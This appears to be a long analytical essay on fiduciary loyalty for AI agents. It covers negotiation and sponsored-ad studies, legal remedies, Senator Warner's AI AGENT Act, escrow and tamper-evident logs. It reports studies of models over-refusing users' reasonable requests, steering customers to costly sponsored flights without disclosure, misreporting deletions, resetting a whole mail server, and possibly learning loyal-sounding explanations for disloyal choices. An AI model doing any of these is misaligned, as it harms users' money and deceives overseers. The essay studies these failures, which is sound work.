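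Liu ran most of the models with their reasoning switched off, did not test the leading commercial models, and tried the checklist on only one model. The other side also exploited every disclosure, which real buyers may not do. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often the best agents fail.

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models, including commercial ones, and counted both leaking a user's secrets and refusing her own reasonable requests as failures. Nine models failed in at most about 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, almost entirely by refusing too much, and would have ranked as the most loyal on a benchmark that measured only leaks. On newly written cases, GPT-5 failed 93% of the time.

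Li and Shi then wrote seven loyalty rules for the models to follow, and trained smaller models to imitate a larger one that had the rules. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to training on a standard of loyalty. Both methods reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Liu also found this trade-off after giving the rules to one model. Breaches became rarer, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Li and Shi believe the trade-off is structural, but their evidence shows only that their methods did not avoid it. Better models may avoid it. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills.

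### Sponsored flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied pressure from the agent's own provider, rather than from the other side as in those negotiations. They told 23 models to act as a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and suggested giving those airlines priority. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

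Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to customers who seemed wealthy 64% of the time and to those who seemed poor 49% of the time. In another experiment, the customer asked for a particular flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they didn't mention the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a test that checked only for lies would have missed this behavior.

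The researchers also estimated what drove the recommendations, by varying the customer's wealth and the commission and fitting the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission.

Here β measures how much the model's choice depends on the cost to the customer, γ measures how much it depends on the company's commission, and α measures the model's tendency to pick the sponsored flight regardless of either. γ is much like the hidden weight on payments in the earlier example of Ana's two funds, and this method estimates it from the model's choices. A loyal agent's γ would be zero. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, and less consistently to the commission. But most also had a moderate or high α, which suggests they were mainly following the company's suggestion rather than weighing its profit.

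When a company tells its software to favor sponsors, the company is the disloyal party because it made the choice itself, as Schwab did when it set its cash percentages. A model that resists such instructions helps protect the customer, but the duty should still fall on the company. The researchers' instructions to serve only the customer were also unreliable. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more in nearly every condition, often over 90% of the time. Developers have since released newer models, so the percentages may be out of date.

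*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated parts of the study on twelve models and found that users could easily protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table. This reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations to zero on both OpenAI models and by a factor of 47 on the ten open-source ones. The paper recommends teaching this in schools. That would help, but fiduciary law exists largely to protect people who don't know what to ask.

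### "Not ready to be Agents"

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, makes the most thorough case against applying the fiduciary standard to AI agents. It argues that each duty requires an ability that AI agents lack, and cites reported failures as evidence. One possible reply, given in the last column of the table, is that the firm could do what the program can't.

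| Duty | What the duty presupposes | A reported failure | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent acts only for its principal | Agents disclosed 124 emails with sensitive personal data after a stranger called the request urgent | Restrict who can give the agent instructions |
| Disclosure | The agent knows what it has done and why | An agent reported deleting names that it still had in its current session | Keep logs and not rely on the agent's account |
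| Care | Competent agents meet a known baseline | An agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email | Test the agent and block drastic actions |
| Obedience | The agent can tell who is instructing it | A copied display name was enough to get administrator access | Verify identity outside the model |

Cheong and colleagues also argue that a program, unlike a human broker, has nothing to lose. A broker who cheats Ana may lose his income, his reputation or his freedom, and the law relies on his fear of those losses to keep him honest.

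Critics are right that a program can't owe fiduciary duties, and this is already the position under US law. But their objection is much weaker if the duty belongs to the firm, which has money and a reputation. Companies have always owed fiduciary duties while working through employees and machines that make mistakes. Erickson gives the same answer to the objection that a tool can't be loyal.

This reply leaves two parts of the objection unanswered. First, several firms shape an agent's behavior, so it may be very hard to prove whose decision caused a loss. Lange's rule that duties follow control assigns responsibility but doesn't provide that proof. Second, nobody has yet established what a competent AI agent does. A court can ask what a reasonable broker would have done because the profession has licensing exams and decades of cases, but benchmarks for AI agents only rank models against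 each other.

Cheong and colleagues want builders to state plainly that their agents are not fiduciaries. That would be more honest than marketing that implies they are, but it should not become another disclaimer. A registered adviser that uses an AI agent to manage a client's money owes that client loyalty even if the agent is labeled a non-fiduciary.

### Users with opposed interests

Suppose Ana is using an agent to sell a thinly traded token, and Ben is using an agent from the same provider to buy it. Every dollar Ana gains on the price costs Ben a dollar. Under the Restatement, a legal agent can serve both sides only if both give informed consent. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

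Separate agents solve part of the problem. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that, in shopping, a general assistant should stay on the buyer's side, and a merchant that wants to sell should use a different agent that openly works for the merchant. Ana's and Ben's agents could run separately in the same way, with neither able to read the other's instructions. But the provider could still read both sets of instructions, so it would need rules about what its staff and systems may do with that information. A single update could also make both agents more willing to settle.

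Users can also compete without dealing with each other. If a thousand customers' agents decide to buy the same small stock, the first orders push up the price for the rest. Human advisers with this problem commonly combine the orders and charge every client the average price. If Ana's order would fill at $10.00 and Ben's equal order at $10.20, both pay $10.10. Ana would do better if her agent served only her, so a duty to many users has to include fairness between them, as a trustee's duty to several beneficiaries already does.

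### People the agent does not serve

Cheong and colleagues warn that demanding undivided loyalty from AI agents could be dangerous. They refer to an "AI henchman" that ignores its provider's safety limits to serve its user. An agent that crashes a plane to profit from falling shares is very loyal in a narrow sense.

Fiduciary law does not demand that, because an agent in law has to follow only lawful instructions. A lawyer who helps a client commit fraud can't plead loyalty. Nay argues more generally that law, unlike an ordinary instruction, already takes account of harm to others, because legislatures and courts have made it with many people's interests in mind. This rules out the plane crash, but it helps much less with harm that may be legal, such as buying the $4,000 token that a seller has listed for $40 by mistake.

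So fiduciary duty can't be the whole of alignment. It covers whether the agent is working for Ana or for someone else, and other laws and safety limits have to protect everyone she deals with. A provider that refuses to let her agent break the law is no more disloyal to her than a lawyer who refuses to break the law for a client.

A fiduciary standard can also go wrong in the other direction, if a firm treats loyalty as permission to overrule the user for her own good. Erickson's example is someone who asks about vaping. A fiduciary assistant could warn of the risks and still answer, much as a financial adviser can tell Ana that a stock is a bad idea and then buy it for her.

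### Gaming a vague standard

"Act in the user's best interest" is vague enough that a firm could adopt it as a slogan without changing how it makes money. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) makes fiduciary duty the first principle for AI financial planning, but warns that payment for order flow, or software tuned to keep users engaged, can bring back conflicts of interest.

A firm can also hide a conflict of interest where nobody is checking, such as in the agent's choice of questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studied this method with a simulated shopping assistant. Suppose fund B pays the provider and distributes income to investors monthly, while fund A costs less and distributes income quarterly. The agent asks Ana whether she would like monthly income, and she truthfully says yes, but it never asks how much she cares about cost. A separate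 program, which has no data on the payment, then recommends fund B because it best fits what she said. An auditor who examined only that program would find no conflict.

Rewarding an agent during training for impressing a judge of loyalty might also teach it to give loyal-sounding explanations for disloyal choices. Nay describes a similar problem with a robot hand, which learned to hover between a ball and the camera because the people rating it then thought it was grasping the ball. Checking what happened to the user's money is safer than grading the explanation, and Liu's benchmark does this by scoring the agent's actions and disclosures with fixed rules.

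Explicit rules don't avoid the problem, because a provider could obey a rule against using payments to rank funds and still choose its questions to favor fund B. A duty to act in Ana's interest would cover the questions too, even if nobody had thought of them when writing the rule. But a duty that broad is also less certain, and the tests of over-refusal suggest that a model unsure of its duties may decline to act. It therefore makes sense to write known abuses into explicit rules, which software can check on every trade, and to keep the broader standard for judging the firm when it finds a way around the rules.

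## Enforcing the duty: remedies, proof and proposed statutes

A duty of loyalty will change how a provider behaves only if a breach costs the provider more than it earns. Suppose a provider runs software agents for 100,000 users and owes each of them a fiduciary duty. The agent for one user, Ana, puts her $10,000 into a fund that costs her $15 more than an equally good one. The fund's manager pays the provider a $40 commission, which the provider does not disclose. The provider earns the same commission on every other user, for a total of $4 million.

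### What the provider has to give back

Compensation would put Ana where she would have been without the breach, so she would get $15. She could claim that from a careless fiduciary too. If the fiduciary was disloyal, she can instead claim the $40 profit, which US lawyers call disgorgement, even if the fund cost her nothing extra. If courts ordered only compensation, the provider would pay $15 per user and keep $25, so it would still have a reason to run the scheme.

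In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the US Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over his profits from a book about the fall of Saigon, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. He had published it without submitting it for the review he had promised.

English courts make a claimant choose between compensation for the loss and the fiduciary's profit. The 1958 Restatement of Agency would generally allow both, which here comes to $55. That seems too much if the fund's manager paid the commission partly out of Ana's extra $15, because the provider would then pay the same money back twice. A court can also order a disloyal fiduciary to return some or all of its fee. If Ana pays $20 a month for the agent, a year's fee is $240, far more than her loss or the commission. In *Burrow v. Arce* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that clients can seek the return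 of a lawyer's fee without proving any loss.

If the provider goes bankrupt, all of these are ordinary debts. A constructive trust is stronger, because it gives Ana a right to particular property. A court imposes it whether or not the provider agrees, treating the provider as if it had held the commission for her. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital* (2014), a firm negotiating the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for investors took a secret €10 million commission from the seller. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the firm held the commission on trust for the investors.

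Tracing is the process of following the value of that property when it changes form. Suppose the provider adds $1 million of its own to the $4 million and buys bitcoin, which rises to $7.5 million. The users contributed 80% of the price, so they can claim

80% × $7.5 million = $6 million,

or $60 each. If the bitcoin falls to $2.5 million instead, they can usually claim a lien on all of it for what the provider owes them. They would get $25 each ahead of other creditors and remain ordinary creditors for the other $15.

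US bankruptcy courts are less generous to claimants. In *In re Omegas Group* (1994), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reasoned that a constructive trust does not exist until a court imposes it, so a claimant without such a judgment before the bankruptcy is usually just another creditor. Users who discover the commission only when the provider goes bankrupt would probably be too late to obtain that judgment.

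### One user, a class action or the SEC

If Ana sues alone, she can expect to recover at most $40 or perhaps some of her fees, and no lawyer will take the case for a share of that.

In a class action, a few users sue on behalf of all of them. Profit is easier to prove than loss here, because the provider's own accounts show $40 for every user, while each user's loss depends on what else the agent could have bought. Suppose the lawyers take 30% and running the case costs another $300,000. If the class recovers the full profit, each user gets

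($4,000,000 − $1,200,000 − $300,000) ÷ 100,000 = $25.

If the class recovers only compensation, and everyone lost $15 as Ana did, the same calculation gives $7.50.

The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a federal statute from 1998, could block this class action. It bars most class actions under state law that allege a misstatement or omission in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities or mutual funds. An undisclosed commission on a fund looks like such an omission, and in *Northstar v. Schwab* (2018) a federal appeals court applied the statute to claims for breach of fiduciary duty. The statute would not apply if the agent had earned its provider commissions on hotel rooms, because those are not securities.

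In federal court, users who lost nothing might also lack standing, the right to bring a case. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), the US Supreme Court dismissed a suit by two retirees over the alleged mismanagement of their pension plan, because their payments had not changed. The decision fits badly with the old rule that a fiduciary must give up a profit whether or not anyone lost money. State courts are free to follow the old rule.

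Enforcement is easier for the SEC if the provider is an investment adviser. On June 4, 2026, in *Sripetch v. SEC*, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, 2026). The defendant had run penny-stock frauds, and the SEC sought over $4.1 million from him, according to Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement*. He argued that without proof of loss there were no victims to receive the money. The Court treated disgorgement as a way to take away unjust gains, regardless of investors' losses.

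The SEC could therefore ask for the provider's whole $4 million. *Liu v. SEC* (2020) limits it to net profits, so if the provider proves $8 of legitimate expenses per user, the amount falls to $3.2 million. *Liu* also generally requires the money to go to victims. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately in *Sripetch* to question whether defendants may now be entitled to a jury, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without Proving Investor Loss*. If they are, these cases will become slower and more expensive, and the SEC may bring fewer small ones.

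| Route | What the provider pays | What Ana gets | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own claim for compensation | $15 | $15, before costs | The claim costs more than it is worth |
| Her own claim for profit | $40 | $40, before costs | The same, and she has to discover the commission |
| Class action for profit | $4 million | About $25 | The 1998 statute and the provider's terms of service |
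| SEC order | Up to $4 million, plus interest and any penalty | Up to $40, if the SEC distributes the money | The SEC has to notice, and have authority over the provider |

Even the SEC's order is a weak deterrent if it only takes back the $4 million profit. If the SEC catches one in four such schemes, a provider loses $1 million on average and keeps $3 million. To eliminate the expected profit, the SEC would have to add a penalty of at least $12 million in each case it caught.

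### *Transamerica v. Lewis*

Ana cannot bring the SEC's case herself. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), a shareholder of a real estate trust sued its adviser for breach of fiduciary duty and excessive fees. The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the antifraud section of the Advisers Act does not let clients sue for damages. Congress had given the SEC the job of enforcing that section.

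The Court did allow a client to sue under another section, which makes contracts that violate the Act void. She can have the contract cancelled and get back what she paid under it, minus the value of what she received. If Ana had paid $240 for work by the agent that was worth $200 to her, she would get back $40, which only happens to equal the commission. The Court excluded compensation for a fall in the value of a client's investments. Ana probably can't recover the commission this way either, because the fund's manager paid it.

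*Transamerica* does not affect claims under state law, and many state courts treat advisers as fiduciaries. Ana would probably plead an ordinary breach of fiduciary duty and use the Advisers Act as evidence of what the provider owed her. This works less well if the provider is not an adviser, because she must first persuade a court that it owed her a fiduciary duty.

### What the terms of service can take away

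Providers' terms commonly disclaim any duty to the user, require her to arbitrate disputes privately, and forbid class actions.

The disclaimer is the least secure of the three if the provider is an investment adviser, because clients can consent to particular conflicts but can't waive the federal fiduciary duty as a whole. Similarly, under the trust law of most US states, a trust document can excuse a trustee's ordinary carelessness but not bad faith or reckless indifference. For other providers, the disclaimer may help show that they never took on a duty.

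The arbitration clause is a bigger obstacle for users. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers sued over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce AT&T's ban on class proceedings. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a similar ban against merchants. The expert evidence needed to prove one merchant's claim could have cost more than $1 million, and the merchant could recover at most $38,549. A user with a $40 claim is therefore very unlikely to persuade a court that arbitrating individually is too expensive.

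Lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. If the provider's terms require it to pay $1,500 in fees per case, 10,000 cases cost it $15 million, several times what it earned. Many companies have since rewritten their terms so that arbitrators handle such cases in batches.

FINRA's rules bar brokers from using arbitration agreements to stop customers from bringing or joining class actions, and FINRA's board enforced this against Schwab in 2014. Ana might therefore be able to join a class action against Robinhood as her broker, but not one against the outside firm whose agent she connected. Her arbitration clause doesn't bind the SEC or any other regulator, because they never signed it.

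### Finding the breach and finding the money

All of these routes assume that somebody knows about the commission. Ana sees a reasonable-looking fund in her account, and $15 a year is hard to notice when the fund's price may move by more than that in an hour. Two rules of fiduciary law help her a little, but only after she has some reason to suspect a breach. Once she shows that the provider had a conflict, the provider normally has to prove that she gave informed consent. In many states, the deadline for suing also does not begin to run while a fiduciary is hiding the breach.

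The software agent has no assets of its own, so a judgment has to be against the provider. Robinhood could pay one, but a startup that has spent the $4 million on computing and salaries may not be able to. Ana would then have no money to trace, and her $40 claim would compete with those of the startup's other creditors.

### Senator Warner's bill

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wants a dedicated regulator to enforce these duties. In a June 2026 letter to the US Treasury, he wrote that AI agents in financial services should owe loyalty "like that of other fiduciaries" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29. On July 21 he introduced it in the Senate as S. 5051, with no other sponsors, according to the US Senate record, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill lapses when the current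 Congress ends in early January unless Congress passes it first.

The bill is partly about competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let users bring their own agents, which it calls "custodial user agents". Such an agent is software that a user has authorized to deal with a large platform for her. It need not hold anything, despite the name.

The duties are in section 3(g) of the June draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarizes the version Warner introduced, and its list is nearly the same.

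| Duty in the June draft | Closest rule in ordinary fiduciary law | In Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of S. 5051? |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit to the agent to the user's detriment | No-conflict and no-profit rules, which do not require any detriment | Yes, as a ban on self-dealing |
| No reasonably foreseeable harm to the user | None this broad | Yes |
| Nothing contrary to the user's directions or reasonable expectations | Duty to follow lawful instructions | Yes |
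| The care of an ordinarily prudent person | Duty of care | Yes |
| Protection of user data, with no use for advertising, profiling or sale | Duty of confidentiality | Yes |
| Real-time records, available to the user | Duty to account | Yes, as "auditable" records |
| No transfer of authority to another firm or its AI without the user's specific authorization | Limits on delegation | Not mentioned |
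| No waiver of any of these duties, even with consent | None, since a principal can normally consent | Yes |

### Where the drafting goes wrong

The ban on self-benefit applies to actions that benefit "the custodial user agent". In Ana's case the provider, not the program, gets the $40, so the provider's lawyer could argue that the ban does not apply. A court would probably reject that argument, because otherwise the ban would never apply. Adding "or its provider" to the phrase would remove the doubt.

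The ban is weaker than the rule in *Keech* and *Boardman* because it requires a detriment to the user. If the fund had cost Ana nothing extra, the provider could keep its $40. Senator Mark Warner seems to intend this. His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* suggests that affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, could be acceptable if the agent has not subordinated the user's interests to its own. Users would then have to prove what a better choice would have been, and fiduciary law lets them claim profits partly to spare them that proof.

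The duty to avoid any reasonably foreseeable harm is too broad, because anyone who buys shares can foresee that they may fall. If Ana tells her agent to buy a risky token, buying it might breach this duty, and refusing might breach the duty to follow her directions. She can't resolve the conflict by accepting the risk, because she can't waive either duty. A court could read the harm clause together with the prudence clause so that only imprudent risks count, but it would be better to write that limit into the harm clause.

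The limit on transferring authority may reach further than Warner expects. If Robinhood lets a model from OpenAI or Anthropic choose the trades, it has arguably passed Ana's authority to an AI system that another entity operates. Robinhood would then need her specific permission, and the model developer would owe her the same duties. That might be good, because the developer probably owes her nothing at present. But the clause may equally be meant only for cases where one agent hires another.

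The draft places the duties on the software, which cannot owe a duty or pay a fine. It requires providers to take "reasonable measures" to make their agents comply, and it attributes violations to the provider if they form "a pattern or practice". Suppose Ana's agent makes one careless purchase that costs her $4,000, and the provider had tested it reasonably well. The agent has violated the act, but nobody is liable. But elsewhere the draft lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, remove a provider from its register for operating an agent that "has violated" the duties, with no mention of a pattern. Warner could avoid the inconsistency by making the provider owe the duties for everything its software does.

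The draft's definition of a provider also covers a user who runs an agent only for herself. If Ana ran OpenClaw on her laptop and wanted to use a platform's official connection for agents, she would have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to protect herself from the software.

### Is it right to forbid consent?

Unlike ordinary fiduciary law, the June draft does not allow a contract or any "form of user consent" to limit the duties. Suppose a provider offers Ana a free agent, explains that it earns commissions, and shows her that they will probably cost her $15 a year. A subscription would cost $240. She might sensibly prefer the free agent, but the draft would not let her have it.

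The argument for the ban is that hardly anyone reads terms of service, so a duty that users can waive by clicking will disappear from every product within months. That argument is strong against blanket waivers but much weaker against consent to one conflict that the provider has explained in dollars. The SEC's approach to advisers, which forbids a general waiver but allows specific consent, would deal with most of the problem. A ban on every form of consent makes more sense for the sale of personal data, because users can't easily estimate what they would lose.

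### Certification and the FTC

Under the June draft, a provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use a platform's official connection, and the FTC could let the provider register by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the provider. A certificate would create a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC could rebut with evidence.

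Certifiers could not belong to a single provider or get most of their revenue from one. This rule would still let a certifier earn 45% of its revenue from each of two providers. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

The FTC would treat a breach as a violation of one of its rules and count each affected user separately. The maximum penalty is over $50,000 per violation, so the theoretical maximum for 100,000 users is over $5 billion, though no court would order that in a case about $4 million. The FTC also has to show that the firm knew, or clearly should have known, that it was breaking the rule, which could be hard if the agent developed the preference in training. The FTC can also ask a court for refunds and damages, but the law ties these to consumers' injury, so they might come to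 $15 per user rather than $40.

Ana could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not give her a right to sue. The AI LEAD Act, another US Senate bill, would make developers directly liable to claimants who prove that a product was designed without reasonable care. But that bill concerns care, and a hidden commission is a problem of loyalty.

Ana's trading account may be outside the AI AGENT Act. Robinhood has roughly 29 million customers, well short of 50 million, so an agent that traded only there would not meet the definition of a custodial user agent. ChatGPT might meet it because it also shops for her on a larger platform. Its duties might then extend to her financial accounts, but the draft is unclear about this.

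Davis Wright Tremaine criticizes S. 5051 for not settling when an agent can bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share a loss when an agent acts without authority. Contract law and the payment error rules would still govern those questions. The June draft sets up a working group on mistakes and fraud by agents, but the group's task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, with no mention of users.

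In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) doubts that the FTC could tell whether an agent had been loyal, because reliable explanations of why an agent acted are not yet available and a plausible mistake about what a user wants may look just like self-dealing. Goodman also points to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 2026 decision that let the President fire members of independent agencies, and warns that a politicized FTC would be deciding which agents may operate. This political risk is serious because removal from the register would cut off all of a company's users, whereas a biased fine affects the company only once. The difficulty of judging loyalty is less damaging than it looks if the FTC examines payments and results and gives little weight to the agent's explanations.

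### Escrow and insurance

Another way to protect Ana is to set money aside before anything goes wrong. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, proposes an Agentic Risk Standard for this. Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* with the example of a user who tells an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent makes an unauthorized leveraged bet instead and loses everything. Under the standard, the job would go like this:

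1. Ana and the provider sign an agreement that describes the job, and her fee goes into escrow.
2. The agent needs her $10,000 before anyone can check the result, so an underwriter estimates the risk and charges a premium. The provider may also have to post collateral.
3. The money is released, and the agent does the job.
4. If the job succeeded, the provider gets its fee. If it failed, Ana can get her fee back, and the collateral and the underwriter cover her loss.

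Ana can also go ahead without underwriting. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing payments between agents, lists four ways such jobs can end: the provider receives the fee, the user gets a refund, the provider forfeits its collateral, or the insurer pays a claim.

This solves the problem of the startup with no assets, and Ana doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or disloyal. In a simplified simulation, *Quantifying Trust* found that underwriting can materially reduce users' losses, but it adds friction and exposes the underwriter to risk. A simulation can't measure how often real agents fail. Lichtenberg reports that the researchers consider pricing the risk of such failures the main bottleneck.

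Pricing is hard partly because copies of the same software can fail together. Take the earlier provider whose 20,000 customers each had a 0.1% chance per year of losing $4,000, for an expected loss of $80,000. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is

$4,000 × √(20,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ $17,900,

so an insurer with about $150,000 could pay every claim in almost any year. But if a faulty update makes all 20,000 agents fail at once, with the same 0.1% chance, the expected loss is still $80,000 and the bad year costs $80 million.

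The standard also works only if someone can tell whether the job succeeded, which is easy for a currency conversion and very hard for "grow my $10,000". It would not catch the hidden commission, because the agent bought a real fund, as Ana asked, and the escrow would therefore release the provider's fee.

### Spending limits and logs

A spending limit is cheaper than insurance and needs no underwriter. It caps Ana's loss at roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before she notices. With a limit of $100 a day, she can lose about $700 if she checks every Sunday, whether the agent misunderstands her, a thief hijacks it or the provider is dishonest. But a limit does not help against a $40 commission on a purchase she authorized.

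For that she needs evidence. A useful log would record her instruction, the options the agent looked at, what it chose, the time, and the version of the software. It would not need to explain the choice. The provider usually keeps the log, which is a problem if the provider is the defendant. One solution is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of data, for each entry together with the previous hash:

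*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

If the provider later alters entry 50, every hash from the 50th on changes. The provider could recompute them all, so it has to regularly give the latest hash to Ana or some other outsider. Even then, an entry could have been false when the provider wrote it, because the chain shows only that nobody changed the log afterward.

The commission itself would not appear in the agent's log, since the fund's manager pays it directly to the provider. The log can still reveal a pattern. Suppose an agent chooses 20 times between two equally good funds, only one of which pays its provider. If it has no preference, the chance that it picks the paying fund at least 18 times is

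(190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. With such a result, a court could reasonably order the provider to open its accounts. Ana's agent chose a fund only once, so her own log proves nothing, and she would need the logs of other users. An arbitration clause that makes each of them proceed alone and in private can therefore hide the breach as well as making it too expensive to pursue.
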